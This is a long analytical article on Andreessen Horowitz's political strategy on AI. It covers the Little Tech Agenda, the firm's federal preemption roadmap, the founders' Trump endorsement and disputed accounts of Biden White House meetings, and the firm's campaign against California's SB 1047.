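# Andreessen Horowitz's political strategy on AI: the Little Tech Agenda and Washington lobbying

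## The firm, its agenda for startups and its critics

Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z after the sixteen letters between the first and last of its name, is a venture capital firm in Silicon Valley. It collects money from large investors, buys stakes in young companies and hopes to sell them years later, when a company goes public or a bigger one buys it. Most stakes return little, and a few successes make up for the rest. Since 2023 the firm has become one of the most active political forces on US AI policy. It argues that government should protect startups from large companies and leave the building of AI models alone.

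Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. Andreessen had co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Horowitz worked with him at Netscape and later ran the software company Opsware. Their past investments include Airbnb and the crypto exchange Coinbase. The firm raised more than $15 billion in January 2026, just after the weakest year for US venture fundraising since 2017, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). That brought its assets under management to over $90 billion, about the same as Sequoia's, according to TechCrunch's *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion*. In August, the firm added $1.1 billion for AI hardware, according to Deutscher's *Andreessen Horowitz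 raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026).

Its AI investments have included Elon Musk's startup xAI, the French model developer Mistral, and the AI companion service Character.AI. The firm has therefore invested in companies that train large models as well as in the small ones that build on them. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta. In June 2026, Masnick (2026) cited that seat in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* as the reason the founders' talk of defending small companies had never been convincing. Stan (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* that in August 2026 the Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but it is awkward for a firm whose political case is about competition.

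### The case for speed

Andreessen published his first long statement on AI policy, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). In it, he promised an AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist, then divided the people calling for rules into Baptists and bootleggers, an old idea from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit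 from a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source rivals.

He argues that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

Economists call this outcome regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, with or without bribery. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed (lawyers, audits, filings), and a large company can spread it over far more revenue than a company of five people can. An incumbent may therefore welcome an expensive rule if it hurts rivals more. This is the best part of the firm's case because accepting it does not require a view on how dangerous AI is.

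Andreessen concedes that impugning the motives of those who warn about AI is not enough, and doing so cannot show that the danger is unreal. He argues that the fear of extinction rests on a "category error". In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It did not evolve in a struggle for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that those who predict catastrophe do not say what would falsify their prediction, or how anyone would know that danger was near.

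Andreessen accepts one common fear about AI, that it will help bad people do bad things. In the full essay, which a16z published on its own site, he replies that hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes. He argues that the state should prosecute them, ban any new bad uses, and use AI for defense. In his view, the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not.

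Four months later came a much broader text. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, never mentions a bill or an agency, but it contains the moral premise for what the firm did afterwards, and the argument goes in steps:

1. Everything good is downstream of economic growth.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources, and technology.
3. Developed societies are losing population, and the use of resources has sharp limits, so technology is the only perpetual source.
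4. Technology feeds on intelligence and energy, and AI expands intelligence.
5. Slowing AI therefore slows the source of everything good, including the medicine and safety that keep people alive.

He concludes from this that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He answers the worry that the gains will all go to the owners by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value and the rest flows to society. If that ratio holds for AI, blocking a product takes about fifty times as much from the public as from the company.

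Late in the manifesto, Andreessen lists its enemies, which he says are ideas, not people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "existential risk". He also criticizes the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must be shown to be safe before its release. He blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale, which he calls perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime.

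In July 2024 the founders set out a political program in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) define Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to the Big Tech incumbents, and call bad government policy the number one threat to it. They argue that companies start small and fight their way up, then use their power to seek laws that newcomers are too small to comply with. In their account, this produces a monopoly or cartel, followed by stagnation, low productivity growth and a politics in which one group can gain only at another's expense. They say Washington lets this happen because big companies show up there and startups do not.

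They say the firm will support politicians who back Little Tech, oppose those who are against it, and work in good faith with those in between, regardless of party or positions on other issues. Later that month, both founders endorsed Donald Trump.

People now cite the agenda in AI debates, but it contains little about AI. The term appears three times, once in a complaint that regulators are starting to treat AI as they had treated blockchain, and twice in passing, in hopes for automated factories and new weapons makers. The agenda shows that the firm disliked the direction of AI regulation in 2024, but it includes no alternative.

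### From slogan to federal framework

The firm's policy staff filled that gap over the following year and a half. In March 2025, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) described the firm's advice to the White House. The fullest spoken account is a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 podcast with Matt Perault, the head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs. Perault gives the core principle as "regulate use, do not regulate development". Under this principle, the law should punish people who use AI to deceive consumers, discriminate or commit crimes, rather than tell engineers how to build AI systems.

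Perault complains that people hear only the second half of the slogan, and that nearly everyone he talks to thinks the firm wants no regulation at all. McCune says he cannot think of any portfolio company for which the firm argues for zero regulation. They also cite some history to support the bootlegger theory. A handful of large companies negotiated voluntary AI commitments with the Biden White House without any startups taking part, and the idea of requiring a license to build the most capable models came partly from industry. This shows that some large companies were willing to accept rules that a new entrant would have found much harder, though it does not prove that they wanted a cartel.

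The same two men defend open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Perault points out that a startup competing with Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or Google has to find data, computing power and very expensive staff, and a free model to build on makes that easier. McCune recalls proposals to ban open-source AI and says some states are still considering the idea. One early argument for a ban was that open release would hand the technology to China. The podcast's host answers that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek turned out to have the technology anyway, and McCune agrees. This reply addresses secrecy but not misuse. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and its user can remove its safeguards, so the main remedy left is to punish the user after the misuse.

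In December 2025 a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine pillars, several of them more demanding than the firm's reputation suggests. Existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law would apply to AI, and enforcers would get the money and technical staff to bring cases. Children under 13 would need parental consent to use AI services. For users aged 13 to 17, providers would have to offer parental controls, make clear that the system is neither a human nor a therapist, and have protocols for users who talk of suicide. A public institute would give startups and researchers access to computing power and data.

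The firm asks for much less on model development. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish an "AI model facts" label, similar to a nutrition label, listing who made the model, when it was released, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its types of input and output, its languages, and its license terms. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, including helping with chemical or biological attacks and evading human control. The nine pillars would not require developers to run their own safety tests, publish the results or delay a release.

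The fifth pillar would have Congress govern the development of models and the states police harmful uses within their borders. This is preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, though the firm avoids the word here. The firm makes two arguments for it. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* describes a startup that must pull engineers off its product each time another state passes a law. It concedes that such a patchwork burdens large platforms too, but says it could "cripple Little Tech". a16z's *Who Regulates AI* makes the constitutional argument that Congress governs interstate commerce, and that a state which sets rules for how models are built ends up setting them for the whole country.

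Many state politicians in both parties disagree. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor insisted on his state's right to act, and California's Democratic governor had already signed a law that requires transparency and safety reports from developers of highly advanced models.

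The firm kept to this line in 2026. Its policy staff discussed the White House's legislative framework on a16z's policy podcast, where the topics again included licensing, regulatory capture and preemption. In November, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*, the firm argued that the greatest nationwide cyber risk lies with a few hundred infrastructure operators and their shared vendors, and proposed an AI-based defense plan led by company chiefs.

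### The critics' case

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, read the 2024 agenda as an investor's wish list. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) writes that the firm owns crypto companies and wants crypto to regulate itself, and that it owns AI startups and wants a hands-off approach to AI. He argues that it opposes Big Tech where the two compete but welcomes it as a buyer for the firm's companies, and that it dislikes government except as a customer. Karpf in effect applies Andreessen's bootlegger test to Andreessen himself. Andreessen had written that anyone who receives a salary or grants for fostering AI panic is probably a bootlegger, and by that standard an investor with billions of dollars in AI is hardly disinterested.

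The agenda provides the best evidence for this reading. Andreessen and Horowitz list the blocking of startup sales to big companies among the government's abuses. Such a sale pays the startup's founders and investors, but it also removes a young competitor and makes an incumbent bigger, which is the outcome they criticize elsewhere in the document. They could reasonably argue that the hope of a sale is what draws money into startups, but they neither make this argument nor mention the tension.

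Karpf goes too far in saying that the firm is fighting a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud. Whatever the firm's position was in 2024, its 2025 roadmap would keep the commission's powers over deceptive practices and calls for more enforcement funding. The firm could also be right that heavy rules would entrench Google, even if it profits from light ones.

The firm replies that its funds run for ten to twenty years, so it gains nothing from a quick boom in products that people come to hate. McCune admits to a16z's listeners that he sounds as if he is "pitching my book" when he tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's, but says he means it.

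The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tried to check this against the firm's investments. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of them, including companion apps linked to suicide, a platform hosting deepfake models that mostly target identifiable women, and gambling and finance companies. He writes at length about Doublespeed, which received $1 million through the firm's Speedrun program in October 2025. Doublespeed uses racks of real phones to operate thousands of fake social media accounts. The accounts search, scroll and comment as a person would until the platforms' filters classify them as human, and then they post AI-generated advertising. The founder has called his company the only bot farm in America with venture backing, and has praised old people as the best niche for such content. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to Johnston's request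 for comment.

Johnston chose the 18 for their notoriety and does not present them as typical. He puts the money involved at hundreds of millions of dollars, around 1 percent or less of what the firm manages, so the survey cannot show that the portfolio as a whole is harmful. It does weaken the argument from long horizons, because the prospect of holding a stake for ten years evidently did not deter the firm from backing a business built on deception. A long horizon makes an investor care about a company's future revenue, but harm to strangers affects that revenue only if customers leave or the law intervenes. "Regulate use" is supposed to provide that legal intervention, and Doublespeed would be a fair test of whether the firm wants it applied to its own companies.

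Safety advocates, by contrast, object that the manifesto names existential risk as an enemy without answering the argument for it. This is true of the manifesto, where Andreessen includes the phrase in a list of slogans and treats those who believe in the risk as suffering from resentment. But he had already given an answer in the June essay, and it is fairer to ask whether that answer works.

Andreessen's case against existential risk mostly does not hold up. The argument for that risk does not require a machine that is alive, only one that effectively pursues an objective in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. A chess program already pursues checkmate without being alive. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, pointed out a related inconsistency. Andreessen calls AI infinitely patient and compassionate when he is promoting its benefits, but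 mere code when someone asks about its dangers. His demand for a testable hypothesis is stronger, since predictions of doom are often vague about warning signs. Yet by December 2025 the firm itself was asking for a federal office to measure whether models can evade human control, which is the kind of test Andreessen said was missing. That request is also hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster.

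Much policy depends on this point. If AI systems have no goals, a human user is behind every harm, and punishing users is enough. But if a system can do serious damage that no user intended, there may be nobody to punish, and the remaining option is to regulate how developers build and test it.

The "murder" claim has a simpler fault. Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause and leaves out those that haste might cause. Let D be the number of people who die because AI arrives later, N the number whom a catastrophe would kill, and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Then delay saves lives on balance whenever

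Δp × N > D.

Suppose that a year's delay would cause a million deaths and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk at zero can ignore this calculation, but Andreessen cannot put every risk at zero, because he has already granted that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments. If causing preventable deaths by slowing a technology down is murder, causing them by rushing it seems to be murder too.

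Andreessen could make one good reply, about China. If a pause in the United States only lets a less careful rival take the lead, it could leave the risk from AI unchanged or even increase it. That is a serious argument, but it depends on who would race and how carefully, so it has to be made case by case. It cannot support the claim that *any* deceleration kills. It is still true that the victims of delay are real and easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

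The last complaint is that preemption would put too little in place of the state laws. Two critics made it in 2026 against other proposals. The LessWrong post *The Federal AI Policy Framework* objected that the White House framework would override state laws where they matter most and replace them with "essentially nothing". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called a bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier models (the most capable of their time). He still judged the bill as written worse than no bill, because its preemption was so sweeping. The firm's roadmap is open to the same objection. California requires safety reports from the developers of advanced models, and the roadmap would move that subject to Congress and offer a label with the model's languages and license terms. The states would keep their laws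 on harmful use and their tort claims, which is more than nothing but very little for someone worried about the model itself.

Some of this disagreement rests on forecasts about AI that no document can settle, but three parts concern facts. The founders say Biden officials told them the government expected only two or three companies to compete in AI and meant to keep those under tight control. McCune, who was in the room, vouches for their account, but others dispute it. The firm says safety rules burden startups, but Perault himself reports that defenders of such rules tell him the rules apply to only three to seven companies. On money, Johnston credits the firm with helping to launch a $100 million super PAC and winning an executive order against state AI laws. McCune answers that the firm is trying to catch up, and that it has spent far less than effective altruists, a philanthropic movement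 that funds much AI safety work, have put into think tanks and nonprofits over ten years.

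## The endorsement of Trump and the disputed White House meetings

On July 16, 2024, eleven days after publishing the Little Tech Agenda, the founders endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. They presented the episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), as a comparison of the candidates' policies on startups, crypto, AI and taxes. According to Fortune, Horowitz called Trump the right choice for Little Tech and apologized to his mother.

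The founders gave three main reasons. One was a Treasury proposal to tax unrealized gains, or increases in the value of unsold assets, at 25 percent a year for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen called it the "final straw". Most of a startup founder's wealth is shares in the company, so a funding round that raised their paper value by $200 million could leave the founder with a $50 million tax bill and no cash to pay it. Andreessen predicted that founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies and that venture capital would end. But the proposal would have let people whose wealth was mostly in untraded assets postpone the tax on those assets in return for a later charge, so forced sales were less certain than he suggested.

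The founders, whose firm is a very large investor in crypto, also accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement. Fortune noted that they left out the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had given regulators a reason to scrutinize the industry more closely.

They objected to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Andreessen said the order would set up an "OPEC of AI", after the oil producers' cartel.

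About ten days before the episode, the founders had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey. In the passages Masnick transcribed, they read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump. Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the transcribed passages show only that the founders discussed the pledge with him. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

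Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, during the 2024 campaign, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. He gave another $844,600 to the Trump 47 Committee, which raised money jointly for the campaign and the Republican Party, and $3 million in spring 2025 to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. The firm and its founders had given MAGA Inc. a combined $12 million, including $6 million in March 2026, according to New York Times figures from May 2026 quoted by Common Dreams. At least $9 million of these donations therefore came after Trump had won the election.

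Horowitz may have hedged his support for Trump. According to news reports in October 2024, he also intended to donate to Kamala Harris's side, but a reported intention is weaker evidence than a filing with the election authorities.

### Four accounts of the same meetings

The founders had gone to Washington in May 2024 to talk to officials about AI. In at least four interviews and podcasts, beginning with the endorsement episode, Andreessen has described what they heard. He told the story to the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes the exchange, and Inside Analysis quotes it more fully. In December he told it to the journalist Bari Weiss, and TechCrunch (2024) and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, quote parts of that version. The last account, to Ross Douthat of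 the New York Times, appeared in January 2025, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints it.

| Account | What officials said, according to Andreessen | How he presents the words | Whom he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own podcast, July 2024 | They had classified areas of physics and were "absolutely capable" of doing it again for AI | "This was verbatim" | The founders list officials they met, but link none of them to the remark |
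| Joe Rogan, November 2024 | There would be "two or three companies" under government control; "don't even start startups" | "They told us", mixed with his own summary ("basically just full government control") | Nobody |
| Bari Weiss, December 2024 | Two or three big companies would sit in a "government cocoon"; "don't fund AI startups" | "They actually said flat out to us" | Nobody |
| Ross Douthat, January 2025 | Two or three large companies, "no start-ups", and secrecy for mathematics or AI "if we need to" | "Their response to us was" | Nobody; "very senior people in the White House" |

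The officials on the founders' July list were Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Power Line (2024), a conservative blog sympathetic to the founders, found it unclear from the later versions of the account who had laid out such a plan and thought it "improbable" that anyone had.

The accounts agree on the main points, and they have a supporting witness in McCune, though he works for the firm.

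The official's wording differs between the two versions, so they cannot both be verbatim. In the July version, the official threatens to classify any area of mathematics that seems to be "leading in a bad direction". In the January version, the official says the government will do so if it needs to, responding to a challenge from the founders, who had asked how anyone could control open-source AI when it is only math and code on the internet. In both versions, secrecy depends on a later judgment that the mathematics has become dangerous, so neither describes a decision already made.

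The claim about startups is harder to pin down because Andreessen combines two claims. He told Rogan that officials said startups could not succeed, which is a forecast about the market, and that the government would not permit them to, which is a policy. In July, Horowitz reported only the forecast, complaining that people in the White House thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. If officials had told the founders two months earlier that startups would be forbidden, the July episode was the time to say so, because it was made to explain their endorsement. Neither Fortune's report nor Masnick's extracts include such a statement, though together they cover only part of the 90-minute recording.

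### Testing the story against the record

Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, would surely have been one of the two or three protected companies. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account, Altman said, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with officials and other companies but had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few companies build AI.

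Altman had an obvious interest in denying a cartel that would have favored him, but he showed no wish to protect the administration and doubted that it was competent enough for such a scheme. He did not attend the meeting with Andreessen, so his denial cannot establish what officials said there. It is still evidence against a developed plan, since somebody would eventually have had to tell the chosen companies.

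The fullest answer from the government's side came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Klein played him Andreessen's account and asked whether he had been part of that conversation. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once but was not sure whether this was the same meeting. He recalled Andreessen raising concerns about startups and competition. He did not directly deny the quoted words, but pointed to the lengthy section on competition in the administration's 2023 order, its instructions to federal agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, and the competition provisions in the law that subsidized chipmaking.

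The 2023 order was far milder than an OPEC of AI. Its main requirement for companies was that developers of the largest models tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. The threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training. The order did not require a license to build AI or limit the number of companies. Buchanan called the test-sharing rule the closest thing to regulation that the administration did, and said it really applied only to "the top couple labs". He said some chief executives told him that complying took one day of employee work. He also said that the labs had not known the rule was coming and that some disliked it, which he offered as proof against regulatory capture. Buchanan is defending his own work, but the order's public text supports his main point.

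The Commerce Department's July 2024 report on open-weight models is stronger evidence. Andreessen told Douthat that officials had said the days of releasing code on the internet were over. About two months after that meeting, the same administration concluded, after seeking wide public comment, that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. Buchanan said it recognized how much such models do for innovation and wanted the government to keep watching as the technology improved. Andreessen could fairly reply that the officials were describing Biden's second term, which never came, and that continued monitoring would have left restrictions possible. But the evidence for his claim would still be almost entirely what his own side remembers.

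It is an exaggeration to say that whole areas of physics research vanished. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for energy is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law hid a great deal of weapons and reactor engineering, but physicists kept publishing about the atomic nucleus in open journals. No comparable statute covers mathematics or AI, and a president's ordinary power to classify reaches only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress would have had to pass a new law to make private AI research secret, so the White House could not have carried out the threat alone, though an official could still have made it in May 2024.

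The founders may have heard a settled plan, careless talk from some officials, or a forecast that they mistook for a policy.

A settled plan has the least evidence behind it. It should have left some trace in drafts, briefings for the favored companies or what officials said to other investors, but none has become public. The published policy is also evidence against one. But a plan for a second term might have been little more than an idea in May 2024, so its absence from the public record does not rule it out.

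Careless talk is a good explanation for the physics remark. Andreessen repeated it within about two months, and it is odd and specific enough that he probably did not invent it. Klein's clip ended before that passage, so Buchanan did not have to respond to it.

The talk of two or three companies looks more like a misunderstood forecast. Buchanan told Klein that "structural dynamics related to scaling laws" push AI toward big companies, although he said the administration had been pushing against them. Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers spend more on computing and data, which makes the best models very expensive. An official who predicted that only two or three companies could afford to compete, and that the government would have to supervise them closely, would have been expressing a common view at the time. Andreessen already expected regulation to produce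 a cartel, so he could easily have heard the prediction as a plan for one.

The best guess is therefore a mixture of careless talk and misunderstanding, which would not require anyone to have lied. The most useful evidence for testing this would be notes made on the day, calendars showing who attended, and any second-term policy drafts. The public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, subject to some exemptions, but the firm could name the officials and publish any notes its own people took now.

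On March 1, 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, replied "True" to the old Weiss clip and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for the AI developer Anthropic. According to MRC Free Speech America, the post received nearly 60 million views. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The a16z Show, Andreessen Horowitz's podcast.

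Sacks offered no name or document from 2024, and officials' later jobs don't show what they said in a meeting. He also made the argument at an awkward time. A speaker on The a16z Show said that in the dispute, the government had "threatened to destroy" a private company for not cooperating, which is close to what Andreessen said he had feared from Biden.

### How much AI mattered to the endorsement

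Andreessen has given several reasons for backing Trump. In July 2024 he said the tax was the final straw. When Rogan asked him that November what one does after such a meeting, he replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" He also gave Rogan another reason, saying that banks had closed the accounts of about 30 tech founders under government pressure. He told Douthat that the campaign against crypto had baffled the founders, who hoped it would pass, and that they entered politics when they saw the same thing coming for AI. In *It's Morning Again in America*, a January 2025 Hoover Institution interview, he traced his break with the Democrats to 2013, when young employees at social media companies began to press for rules on hate speech and misinformation.

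Andreessen could have had all these reasons at once. But he began describing the meetings as the turning point only after the election, and his July 2024 account deserves more weight because he gave it at the time. As TechCrunch pointed out, he had also published his case against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the meetings, so they may have hardened an opposition he already held.

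Critics offered other explanations for the endorsement. In the discussion *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* (Hendrix, 2024), Dave Karpf attributed it mostly to the firm's crypto losses. The political scientist Henry Farrell disagreed slightly. He thought the founders sincerely believed that entrepreneurs drive progress, and he was struck by how hurt they sounded that senior officials were not eager to see them. They had tried and failed to meet Biden, and had asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission.

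Masnick argued in June 2026 that access had been the founders' real aim. The Trump administration had just made Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and had limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both actions went well beyond anything in Biden's order, yet Masnick found no public sign that the founders regretted their choice. Their silence is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of government control over AI decided their vote. It does not prove that they never cared about AI policy, because people who still hope to influence a government often keep their objections private. AI was probably one serious reason among several, and the tax proposal and the crypto cases seem to have mattered at least as much.

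## SB 1047 and whether AI safety rules burden startups

While the founders were endorsing Trump in the summer of 2024, their firm was fighting an AI safety bill in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced SB 1047 that February to make the developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. The firm said the bill would hurt startups, and Wiener said it did not apply to them. They were partly talking about different kinds of burden. A law can burden a startup directly by giving it duties, or indirectly by changing what another company does, for instance by leading the developer of a free model the startup uses to stop releasing it.

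### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would have taken on the bill's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

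SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan before training it. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the plan, test the model before release, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

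SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable damage by models acting with little human supervision. The bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask for damages and court orders. The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care, so a catastrophe alone did not make it liable.

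### The firm's campaign

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. On June 6, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) presented the bill to the firm's podcast audience as a threat. Two weeks later, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) asked people to call their Assembly members and complain online. The firm also published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, reports that the firm hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

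Andreessen Horowitz had allies in opposing the bill. The startup incubator Y Combinator wrote its own letter, which more than 140 tech companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the bill's shutdown rule would devastate the open-source community. Lovely points out that she did not disclose the firm's investment in her AI company.

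Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out its full case against SB 1047 in a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2. The firm argued that American law normally leaves software alone until it reaches customers, and then punishes harmful conduct. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, including on models that nobody sold. The bill clearly breached the firm's usual principle of regulating the use of AI rather than its development. Whether that was a fault depends on whether punishing a user after a mass-casualty attack is an adequate remedy.

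The argument about open-weight models is better because it does not depend on the firm's principle. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. If it may be held liable for modified copies, its safest choice is not to publish, which would deprive startups of the free models they build on. Midha compared this to holding a carmaker responsible for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. But his remedy was very broad, since he said that "there should be zero liability at the model layer."

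The firm also argued that the thresholds would become outdated, and that rules meant for large companies would soon apply to small ones. Its letter cited 1990s export controls on "supercomputers," whose limits today's smartphones would exceed, and estimated that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year.

### Which claims were accurate

Wiener had already replied to the firm and Y Combinator on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z regarding Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He called several of their claims false and asked both for detailed amendments, which he said he had not received. On August 15 he amended the bill himself. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. Because of these changes, some of the firm's claims were fair to the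 earlier draft but not to the bill that passed.

The draft bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", and Midha said no rational founder would "risk jail time". Both were wrong, because perjury requires a knowing lie. The introduction to Midha's interview more accurately described the risk as misrepresenting a model to the regulator. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but complained, reasonably, that officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, which had created the bill's only new criminal liability.

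Midha also said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Wiener later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which courts have long applied in negligence cases.

The firm had a point about the "kill switch" requirement. Wiener said he had made it "crystal clear" that the duty to shut down a model ended once the model left the developer's possession. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is generally critical of the bill's opponents, found the wording ambiguous. One passage of the draft limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, while another applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity.

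Wiener responded to concerns about new liability by saying, correctly, that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, but the bill also added new duties and penalties. He understated the bill's reach in July when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. According to Brookings, the draft at that time allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm, and Anthropic requested the amendment that narrowed this.

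Andreessen Horowitz said early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing startups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a model, not salaries, data or money in the bank. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, but the three models were newly trained, and the threshold for new models was 10^26. Wiener said no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26.

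Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case on fine-tuning. The draft of SB 1047 set no dollar minimum for it until the August amendments added a $10 million floor, which addressed most of the concern about small companies.

Contrary to the firm's prediction, falling computing costs would have taken models out of the bill's coverage. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $120 million today and the price of computing then halves. The same run costs $60 million, and the bill no longer covers it. A developer would need more than 1.67 × 10^26 operations to spend over $100 million. Coverage could have spread only if more companies spent over $100 million on computing for a single model. Some of them might have been startups in the firm's sense, since it had invested in xAI and Mistral, but they would not have been tiny companies.

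### A startup that spends $5 million

A startup might, for example, spend $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model that took $200 million and more than 10^26 operations to train.

The startup would have had no obligations under the bill's rules for developers. Its $5 million fine-tuning cost is half the bill's $10 million threshold, so it would not have needed a safety plan, an auditor or a shutdown switch. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied.

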